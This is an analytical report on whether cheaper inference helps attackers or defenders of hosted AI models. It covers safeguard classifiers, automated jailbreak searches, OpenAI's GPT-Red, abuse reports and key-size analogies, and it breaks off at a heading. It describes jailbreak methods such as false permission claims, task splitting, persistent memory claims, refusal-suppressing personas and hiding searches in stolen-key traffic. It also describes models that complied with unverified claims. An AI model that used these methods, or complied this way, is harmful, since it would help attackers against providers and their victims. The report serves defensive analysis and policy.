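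If every price fell tenfold, the checks would cost $1,000 a day and the search $33, so the ratio between them would stay the same. But small models have become much cheaper while flagships have not, which helps providers that use a small model to guard a flagship. Suppose a model at least as good as GPT-4 has to check a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer. In 2023, GPT-4 itself had to do this, which cost 6 cents and added two thirds to the 9-cent price of the exchange. In late 2026, GPT-6 Luna can do it for 0.02 cents, which adds 0.4% to the price of a 4.8-cent flagship exchange. The cheapest models are the hardest to guard economically, because the same check adds a third to the price if Luna also writes the answer.

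Checking all billion queries in the example at 0.02 cents each would cost $200,000 a day, or 20% of the provider's bill. To bring that down to near 1%, the provider has to skip the full check on most queries.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write example conversations. The researchers then train two classifiers on these conversations, one to read prompts and another to read answers as the target model generates them.

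They tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it and received $95,000 in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. (In the separate 3,700-hour exercise mentioned earlier, participants did find a universal jailbreak.)

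The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the model's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and its inference cost by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human testers never attacked this version, so their 4,720 hours of testing are weak evidence of how well it would have held up.

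Cheaper inference can improve classifiers like these in two ways. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and lower prices let a provider run a larger one for the same money. They also found that more training data helped, and since a language model writes that data, cheaper inference lowers the cost of producing it.

The biggest savings since then have come from better design, though. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made it harder for attackers to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless by itself, but raised the cost by half. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, so only about 10% of traffic reached the exchange classifier.

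In the final version, a linear probe checks traffic first. The probe is a simple formula that turns the target model's internal activity into a harmfulness score. The model computes that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores.

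The table compares the four systems. A high-risk flaw is a jailbreak that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk flaws per million test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
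| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's cost, not of the whole inference bill. If the older system added 23.7% to that bill, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add about 0.8%. The provider in the example would then spend about $8,300 a day on it instead of $237,000. There would be at most 500,000 refusals a day, some of them correct.

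An attacker doesn't get this saving, because the probe needs access to the inside of the target model, which only the provider of a hosted model has. OpenAI has adopted a similar idea. Its two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The evidence that the final version is also more robust is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk flaw. If it had been as weak as the system in the first row, they would have found 3.7 such flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results don't show whether the final version is more robust than the two in the middle rows.

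Human testing can also miss jailbreaks that an automated search finds. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Classifiers may still reduce the value of the jailbreaks that get through, because the attacker has to disguise the exchange. When the researchers applied two such disguises to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. These relative losses, known as the jailbreak tax, are 34% and 56%. The gap between them suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less, and newer models may lose less accuracy with any disguise.

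### Longer reasoning

Cheaper inference also means a provider can afford to let the model reason for longer before it answers. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this defence on two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. On tasks with a clear rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring planted instructions, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

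The results for harmful requests were mixed. An attacker program that rewrote such requests still succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. After the program removed the stated harmful purpose, the reply might no longer break OpenAI's rules, even though the judge counted it as a success.

Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed. Attackers also have to pay for the extra reasoning. If the highest level used 5,000 more tokens per attempt at late-2026 flagship prices, the average cost of a successful attack would rise about 11-fold, from 53 cents to $5.60. But an honest customer's cost per query would also rise about fivefold, which is a lot to charge everyone for doubling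 the number of attempts an attacker needs.

Later work on open-weight models found a similar split. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how models handled harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

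Longer reasoning can even make a model less safe if the attacker can read it, because the reasoning may contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out. The risk adds up over tokens as it does over repeated attempts. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer. Most large providers hide the reasoning, but the lab that sent Claude 12,000 requests to try to reveal it found some methods that worked.

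*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for the uneven results. It argues that extra reasoning helps more when the attack resembles something in the model's training data, and reports that reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, longer reasoning would help a provider more after it has trained its model on attacks. This fits FAR.AI's observation that flagship models, which have already had a lot of safety training, are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings.

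### GPT-Red

Training on attacks requires many good ones. OpenAI's solution, in July 2026, was *GPT-Red*, an attacker model trained against the models it was meant to improve. It mainly generates prompt injections, which can arrive through an email or a web page, for example. Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from a user who wants harmful help, a prompt injection often has an honest user as its victim.

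OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. In each round, the training program picks a task, a defending model, a goal such as leaking private data, and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. The attacker model drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises the attack based on the result before submitting a final version. If that version breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach, the attacker earns nothing. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything.

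The attacker and the defenders both learn from each round. As the defenders learned to resist simple attacks, the attacker had to find more complex ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent flagship models, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

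The attacker's method also uses its queries efficiently. In a separate test, OpenAI had an untrained attacker model use the same number of queries either for independent attempts, as in Best-of-N, or for sequential attempts in which it learned from each failure. The sequential search succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Outside attackers can search in sequence too, but *GPT-Red* often had information they would lack, including the probabilities the defender assigned to each token.

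In prompt-injection scenarios it hadn't trained on, *GPT-Red* found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it also got the real one to offer an expensive item for 50 cents.

OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% of one particularly hard class of direct prompt injections, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In a new automated exercise with indirect injections, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general capability.

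Most of these tests used the same attacker that had supplied the training data, so they may overstate the gain against other attackers. When OpenAI held back whole types of task and its strongest attacks from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them. It resisted every attack in a set written by people, except one that the judge had marked wrongly.

These gains don't show that GPT-5.6 is harder to jailbreak. OpenAI included some jailbreak tasks, but it says the attacker had less training on them. The system card describes a separate effort that is more relevant to jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in NVIDIA A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it continues to run automated tests after release.

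At an assumed $1.50 an hour, those 700,000 hours would cost about $1.05 million. That is over 3,000 times the price of the queries in the $330 search, but less than a third of what a 1% overhead costs the example provider each year. A search is a one-off expense for a defender too, and every user benefits from what it finds. The provider also pays its model's running cost rather than the list price, and doesn't have to replace banned accounts.

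### Who gains more

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that attackers gain more than defenders from cheap computation. It studies adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model, add the attacks to its training data and retrain it. The experiments mostly used small models, with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, that sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email.

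Adversarial training worked well at first. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The researchers then measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of training. The relationship was roughly:

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*

*A* is the attacker's computation, *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training, and *s* is the slope of the line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. In the main comparison, *s* was below 1 for every model size. If both sides doubled their computation, the attacker's success rate rose.

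Suppose *s* is 0.5 and computation becomes ten times cheaper. A defender with a fixed budget can do ten times as much training, which multiplies the computation an attack needs by about 3.2. At the lower price, the attack still costs only about a third as much as before. To keep its cost the same, the defender would have to do 100 times as much training, which means spending ten times as much money.

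However, Howe and colleagues also found that larger models needed more computation to attack for a given amount of defensive computation. If that trend continues, defence could eventually take less computation than attack. They note that they tested only one defence, and that more efficient kinds of adversarial training might change the slope.

The comparison also favours the attacker because it sets the computation needed to change one input against training that protects the model on all inputs. Attacking a thousand different inputs means repeating that computation a thousand times. A universal jailbreak would remove the need to repeat it, but the attacks in this study worked on one input at a time. The strongest of them, GCG, also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders can't get for a hosted flagship.

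FAR.AI found that some flagship models cost more than a hundred times as much to break as others, so a provider with weak safeguards could gain far more by catching up than attackers gain from a tenfold price cut. The best-defended models may also become easier to attack as computation gets cheaper, but the gap between providers shows that this is not yet the main problem for most of them.

A provider can also patch what it finds. In the earlier example of FAR.AI's formula, one candidate in 50 was a universal jailbreak and finding one cost $6.40. If fixes reduced that to one in 1,000, the cost would rise 20-fold to about $128. The provider could test 1,000 candidates itself for about $128 and would pay only once, while every new attacker would face the higher cost. If token prices fell tenfold, the provider's cost and the attacker's would both fall to about $13, but the fixes would still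 make a jailbreak 20 times as expensive to find.

Patching works this well only if the fixes cover variations that the provider hasn't tested, and adversarial training often doesn't achieve this. In the study by Howe and colleagues, models trained to resist attack text at the end of a prompt gained no reliable protection when the attacker moved the text to the beginning. The attacker needs only one remaining weakness. The developer of an open-weight model also can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

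Cheaper inference probably helps defenders most when they own the model, test it continuously and can change it within days. Providers that leave the same safeguards in place for a year don't get this benefit, while attackers' costs keep falling.

### People and programs as testers

Automated testing costs much less per attempt than human testing. In the test of Anthropic's final version, people made about 114 attempts an hour. At $100 an hour, each attempt would cost 88 cents, which is 18 times the 4.8 cents for a flagship attempt and about 1,750 times the cost of a query in the $330 search. OpenAI's main complaint is that human testing takes too long to organise and can't produce enough varied attacks to train on.

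A bounty lowers the price of human work because it pays mostly for success. Anthropic's $95,000 in bounties comes to about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours, so participants did much of the work unpaid. A provider can't count on getting that much unpaid work for every new model.

People still find things that a program may not look for. In Anthropic's 2025 test, one report exposed an error in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Other participants got high scores mainly by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers. The *GPT-Red* paper also warns that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that its model would not consider. FAR.AI's expert did much better than random search, so a provider would probably do best to pay people for new ideas and use programs to test variations on them.

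Bounties can also help defenders benefit from cheaper tokens. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). At 4.8 cents a try, that reward would cover about 520,000 tries, and a tenfold price cut would raise the number to 5.2 million. But only the first person to succeed gets the full reward, so a researcher who expects strong competition would spend much less than $25,000 searching.

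## What abuse reports show about attackers' methods and costs

Tests by researchers and developers show that automated jailbreak search can work, but the abuse reports of 2025 and 2026 contain little sign that criminals or spies use it. In many of the reported cases, attackers got past a model's safeguards with a simple claim, such as having permission to test a system. Others stole access to a model or switched to one without safeguards. In the case closest to a large search, a lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests to reveal its hidden reasoning, but it wanted training data, not help with an attack.

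### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

The most direct evidence comes from a study published in August 2026 by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a log of the user's prompts on the user's machine. Some attackers accidentally exposed these logs online, and Talos collected them, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs contain the attackers' prompts and, in some cases, the model's responses.

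Talos found that most of the time, the attacker claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied. Attackers often said they owned the target, or that it was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Talos found no elaborate disguises or encodings, but some attackers split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. One fraudster, probably Russian, saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory so it applied to every later session.

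The models sometimes accepted these claims against the evidence. One man who ran a bulk-mail operation asked whether it was legal to email people listed in several large data sets. The model replied that many of them had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. When he claimed that they were all former users of his site, the model reversed its assessment and offered its own innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

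The table covers seven of the operations that Talos describes.

| Operator | How the operator dealt with safeguards | What the model did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding targets with traffic | Claimed to be testing a home network | Wrote the software | Apparently nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs |
| Bulk mailer | Claimed that the recipients were former users | Built and maintained the mail system | Tens of millions of records |
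| French-speaking credential thief | Unknown, since no conversation survives | Helped build a program that exploits a known flaw | 9,180 hosts on the target list, data from 54 |
| Spanish-speaking cryptocurrency thief | Switched to a model without safeguards | Looked for flaws in Telegram apps, partly unsupervised | Over 1,300 users' data from one app |
| Users of the Hephaestus attack toolkit | Divided the work among many agents and used neutral wording | Ran whole intrusions | Several compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia |
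| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Claimed to own the sites | Ran tests and wrote attack tools | Over 500 commands in 64 sessions |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Described live services as a hacking contest | Looked for free ways into paid AI and video services | Over 4,200 actions in two sessions |

These operators automated a lot of work, but they did so to carry out attacks rather than to search for jailbreaks. The Portuguese-speaking tester ran a brute-force search for a password, using a program the model had built. The program tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Because the program sent the passwords without calling the model, the number of tries barely affected the token bill.

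When a model refused, the operators argued, repeated their claim, started a new session or changed models. The Spanish-speaking thief spent a long time trying to persuade one model before switching to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. Talos does not describe anyone responding to a refusal by running a program to generate and test jailbreaks.

Talos doesn't report what the attackers spent on models. If each of the Chinese-speaking operator's 4,200 actions took one query to a flagship model at 4.8 cents, the total would have been about $200. Coding assistants resend much of the conversation at every step, so the actual cost could have been several times higher, unless a flat subscription covered it. Cost mattered to some users. One novice kept telling the model to use as few tokens as possible, and Axios reports that some attackers seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts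 instead of paying.

The study has serious limits. Talos doesn't give the number of logs or attackers in its collection, or count how often a claim of permission failed, so readers can't convert "most of the time" into a success rate. Some of the people in the logs may have been legitimate testers. The sample also leaves out attackers who were careful enough to hide their logs.

Even a careless attacker's search might not appear in these logs, because they come from coding assistants and a search program would normally query a model's API directly. The logs could contain an attacker's request for help writing such a program, but probably not the thousands of queries it then sent.

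The type of request may explain why plain claims of permission succeeded in the logs while FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI chose clearly harmful requests, while a paid security tester might need help with many of the tasks in the logs. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that this puts models in a difficult position. A model usually can't verify a claim of permission from a prompt, so a provider that wants to stop false claims has to check who its customers are.

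### What Google and Anthropic have caught

Google's reports describe similar methods. According to Computer Weekly's coverage of Google's findings from early 2025, a state-backed group pasted publicly available prompts into Gemini and added requests for code. The group gave up after Gemini answered one request and refused two others. By November 2025, attackers were posing as students in hacking contests, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

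Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who told a model to act as a security expert. It also reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code that exploits them. Judged by volume alone, this activity could be mistaken for a jailbreak search. The report also describes automated systems that register accounts, abuse free trials and rotate between accounts. An attacker could use the same systems to spread a jailbreak search across many accounts.

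Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it passed. An automated jailbreak search follows the same cycle against a model's safeguards. The group clearly had the skill to automate this kind of search, but it may have had no reason to run one against Claude's safeguards, since Claude was already doing much of its work.

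Apart from one distillation campaign, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Their safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers also had less than three of the nine months covered by the report to misuse Fable 5, which had been public only since June. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

The logs of an intrusion campaign against Mexican government bodies, in which attackers collected about 150 gigabytes of data, include repeated attempts to jailbreak Claude. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico*, based on data from the attackers' servers, describes these attempts and "iterative prompt engineering". A person can reword prompts by hand, so this isn't good evidence of an automated search.

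Automation may still spread to jailbreaking. Google's November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents. A system that can plan and run an intrusion could probably run a jailbreak search too.

### Stolen access

Some attackers avoid the price of inference by stealing access to a model, which security researchers call LLMjacking. They may use a stolen API key, the code that identifies which customer to bill, or a company's model server that is open to anyone on the internet. The security company Sophos (2026) found criminals selling keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

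Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), which covers this research, reports fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off access. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026), a Russian report on the same research, describes half a million requests in eight hours and thieves who sold unlimited access for $60.

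At 4.8 cents a try, $100,000 would pay for about 2.1 million tries on a flagship model, over three times the 660,000 queries that Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) needed against Anthropic's classifiers. At half a million requests every eight hours, BPJ's queries would take under eleven hours. However, these reports describe resale and cyberattacks, not jailbreak searches.

A thief with a stolen key can also hide a small search among a company's normal traffic. Suppose the company sends a million harmless queries a day and the classifiers wrongly flag 0.35% of them, or 3,500. If the thief adds 1,000 harmful queries and the classifiers flag half of them, the total rises only to 4,000. A BPJ search completed in one day would add 330,000 flags, raising the total to about 95 times the usual number, which the provider should easily notice.

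The company itself is less likely to notice, because BPJ's queries would add only $330 to its bill. A company that spends thousands of dollars a day could easily overlook that, although charges of $100,000 a day attract attention. The thief doesn't pay for the inference, but lower prices still make the theft harder to spot on the bill. A stolen key can also keep working long enough for a slow search. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals used one for about three weeks.

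Exposed model servers are less useful for attacking a flagship. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models locally. These servers mostly offer open-weight models, which could serve as the attacker model and the judge. But those two made up only about 2% of the cost of the late-2026 search against a flagship, so an attacker would still have to pay for the flagship's tokens or steal a key.

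In June 2026, Clark caught someone using such a server to develop an automated hacking tool. The tool made hundreds of model calls per attack and requested several commercial models by name, so its developer had apparently switched from paid services to a free server. All its targets were on private practice networks, and Clark doesn't know whether the developer meant to attack real victims. Between March and May, Zenity Labs caught three other operators using its decoy servers to run hacking tools. One used a persona designed to suppress refusals.

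In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that steals access and uses a jailbreak. The agent's operators sent its full instructions to a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The instructions told the model to find new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They presented the theft of secrets as ordinary development work and gave the model a fictional role in which refusing was a betrayal.

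A hundred thousand steps would cost $4,800 on a flagship model at 4.8 cents each, or $60 on a small model at 0.06 cents each. The actual cost would be higher, because the request also carried about 74 tool descriptions. The hijacked model's owner would pay, and the operators would avoid having their own accounts banned.

The agent automated the cyberattack, but the jailbreak was a fixed text that the operators sent with its instructions. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, but most were attempts to find models, use stolen keys or find configuration files, so the total is not a count of jailbreak attempts. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) also reports that the honeypot didn't run the attackers' tools. Symantec's evidence therefore shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but doesn't show how well it would have worked.

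### Models sold without safeguards

An attacker who doesn't need a flagship model can also rent a model that rarely refuses. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports that the startup Abliteration.ai began selling access to altered open-weight models in September 2026. The company changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests by default but keeps its general abilities. One of its models is a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

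The $20 is less than a fifth of FAR.AI's $102 estimate for finding a chemical-domain jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and the buyer needs no jailbreaking skill. The difference in capability may be small for some tasks. The original GLM-5.3 roughly matches Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. By the break-even rule, a search against a flagship therefore makes more sense for a criminal who needs working exploits.

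Mills also describes a test in which the Financial Times and the safety group Alice removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The test took place in May, before the service launched, so it shows how easy the technique is but doesn't show how well this company applies it. It also suggests that many attackers could remove the safeguards themselves instead of paying the $20.

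### Why a search could go unreported

The lack of reported searches is partly to be expected, given what they cost. A false claim of permission takes a minute to type and often works, so few attackers would pay even $102 for a search before trying one. For the same reason, the reports are little help in predicting what attackers would do if such claims stopped working. Most of the detailed cases involve hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike, so they provide almost no evidence about people who want help with a biological weapon. Those people have no equally ordinary excuse and face much stricter classifiers, so a search would be more useful to them.

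An investigator who starts from a harmful use of a jailbreak could also miss the search that produced it. Suppose an attacker finds a universal jailbreak with 660,000 queries from one set of accounts, then uses it a month later from a new account. In the new account's history, the investigator would find one strange prompt that worked the first time. If someone else bought the jailbreak, the buyer's logs would contain no record of how the seller had found it.

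Criminal forums offer jailbreaks, but the offers are weak evidence that the jailbreaks work. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (June 2026) reported offers for recent Claude models on the messaging service Telegram. One forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, a day after its release. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the user could get past the model's safeguard classifiers. Bitsight, another security company, found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still in circulation, although providers have had years to block them.

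Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A large automated search would probably count as novel, so the absence of one from Anthropic's reports is some evidence that it hasn't caught many. But a provider may not publish a search if it banned the accounts early and saw only a failed attempt, or if the search succeeded and a report would publicize the weakness.

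Talos describes about ten operations in detail. If these were a random sample of attackers and none ran a search, the true share who do could still be as high as about a quarter, at 95% confidence. With 300 attackers, the upper limit would be 1%. Talos found no sophisticated techniques in its whole collection, and that finding would be much more informative if Talos published how many attackers the collection covers. The number still wouldn't correct for the missing API traffic and careful attackers.

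Abuse reports would help most if they gave, for each case, the number of queries before the first success, the share of queries that raised flags, and the number of accounts. A few queries from one account, with hardly any flags, would suggest a false claim or a copied jailbreak, while hundreds of thousands from many accounts, with half flagged, would suggest an automated search. Query volume alone isn't enough to identify an automated search, as APT45's thousands of prompts show. Anthropic already publishes account and exchange counts for distillation campaigns, so it could probably do the same for other kinds of misuse.

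Providers could also publish how many suspected jailbreak searches they stop each quarter, including unsuccessful ones, and whether the attackers paid for their own tokens. If the number rose after price cuts, but only among paying attackers, that would be fairly good evidence that cheaper inference caused the increase.

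## Should robustness targets rise with attackers' budgets?

Whether or not attackers already run automated searches, developers have to decide how much effort their safeguards should withstand. Cheaper inference makes that decision harder, because many attackers may be able to afford a search next year that few can afford today. Cryptographers have faced the same problem for decades.

### How cryptographers plan for cheaper attacks

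A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. If the cipher has no known weakness, an attacker has to try one key after another. A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no computation to ordinary use. As Ehghaghi and colleagues point out, the test in classical security is whether an attack is feasible on a realistic budget, not whether it is possible at all.

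Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this test into a schedule. They assumed that a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's DES cipher, gave adequate commercial protection in 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. Cheaper computing then calls for two thirds of a bit more each year, and bigger budgets for another tenth:

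bits needed = 56 + (0.667 + 0.1) × (year − 1982)

The formula gives 70 bits for 2000 and 90 for 2026, and most of the increase comes from cheaper computing rather than richer attackers. Cryptographers can easily stay ahead of it. The shortest key in AES, the current standard cipher, has 128 bits, which the formula wouldn't require until the mid-2070s (leaving aside quantum computers). If computing became 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, the formula would add 2.3 to 3.3 bits a year for that alone, which would still be easy to provide.

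Most software has no key length to measure, so Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring security by the cost to break, which is roughly the least anyone would have to spend to find and use a new way into a system. Public rewards help to estimate it. If capable people know about a $25,000 reward and nobody claims it, the cost to break is probably higher than that. The measure includes labour, tools and replacement accounts, so it is broader than FAR.AI's estimate, which covers only the target model's tokens.

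### What happens to a $10,000 search

Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes $10,000 worth of queries. If the price per attempt falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the same search will cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two. For a search to cost $10,000 two years from now, it would have to cost $250,000 to $1 million today.

This calculation assumes that the price of querying the model under attack falls, but flagship prices often don't. If Anthropic kept Fable 5.2 at its current price for two years, a search that costs $10,000 today would still cost $10,000. The 5- to 10-fold rate applies only if the attacker can switch to a cheaper, equally capable model, and only if that model takes no more attempts to break.

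The calculation also assumes that access isn't the main expense. In the earlier example with $5 accounts, a tenfold fall in token prices cut the total cost of Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) by less than 2%.

Finally, it assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. Patches can raise that number, and better search methods can lower it. Lenstra and Verheul treated progress in code-breaking separately from cheaper computing, and that separation matters even more for jailbreaks. BPJ took months of research, but its queries cost less than a thousandth of what the earlier human effort against Anthropic's classifiers would have cost at $100 an hour. Two years of falling prices would reduce costs only 25- to 100-fold, so BPJ could not have been predicted from prices alone.

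Developers of hosted models have one advantage over cryptographers. An attacker can copy an encrypted message now and break it in 20 years, so the key has to be long enough for the whole period. The safeguards on a hosted model only have to last until the provider next tests and updates them. Prices fall about 1.5- to 1.8-fold in three months, so if the provider tests quarterly, a search that costs $18,000 at one test would still cost at least $10,000 at the next. Frequent testing can therefore replace most of the safety margin that a two-year forecast would require.

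### Dollars, queries, hours or accounts

A robustness target gets stricter as inference prices fall if it is set in dollars, but not if it is set in queries. At 4.8 cents a query, $10,000 pays for about 208,000 queries. If the price falls tenfold, the same budget pays for about 2.08 million, so a developer with a $10,000 target has to withstand ten times as many queries. A target of 208,000 queries stays the same, although an attacker can then send that many for about $1,000.

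| Unit of the target | Effect of a tenfold fall in token prices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The safeguards must withstand up to ten times as many queries | A developer can meet the target by raising prices |
| Queries | The target stays the same, but costs an attacker a tenth as much | Some search methods need far fewer queries than others |
| Expert hours | No direct effect, but cheap models may do some of the expert's work | Experts differ greatly in skill |
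| Accounts lost | No effect | A short search may lose hardly any accounts |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly reports how long experts need to jailbreak a model, which rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the example mentioned earlier. Still, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. The time needed depends heavily on the kind of misuse. Davies describes a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms.

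The results from 2026 don't show a further steady rise. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks, and that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking OpenAI's final fix. For Claude Fable 5, AISI needed hours to jailbreak a single exchange and days to extend the jailbreak to long tasks with tools. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours.

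The Fable 5 jailbreak was probably not universal. In late June, Anthropic stated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, and it says outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards. AISI's few hours are hard to compare with those thousands because testers differ in skill and in how they define success. A developer with a target of, say, 100 expert hours could meet it by hiring less capable experts.

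Expert hours also depend on the experts' tools. A specialist who starts an automated search and checks the result the next day may have worked for only an hour. As inference gets cheaper, specialists can automate more of the work, so the hours they spend on a jailbreak may fall even if the safeguards stay the same.

A target based on accounts would measure how many accounts an attacker loses to bans, which most jailbreak tests leave out. AISI ran BPJ from accounts that were exempt from bans, so its results don't show how many an outsider would have lost. To find out, evaluators would need to use ordinary accounts or record when the provider would have closed theirs. They could then add the price of the lost accounts to the cost of tokens and labour, which would bring the dollar figure much closer to Schechter's cost to break.

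### What developers have to meet now

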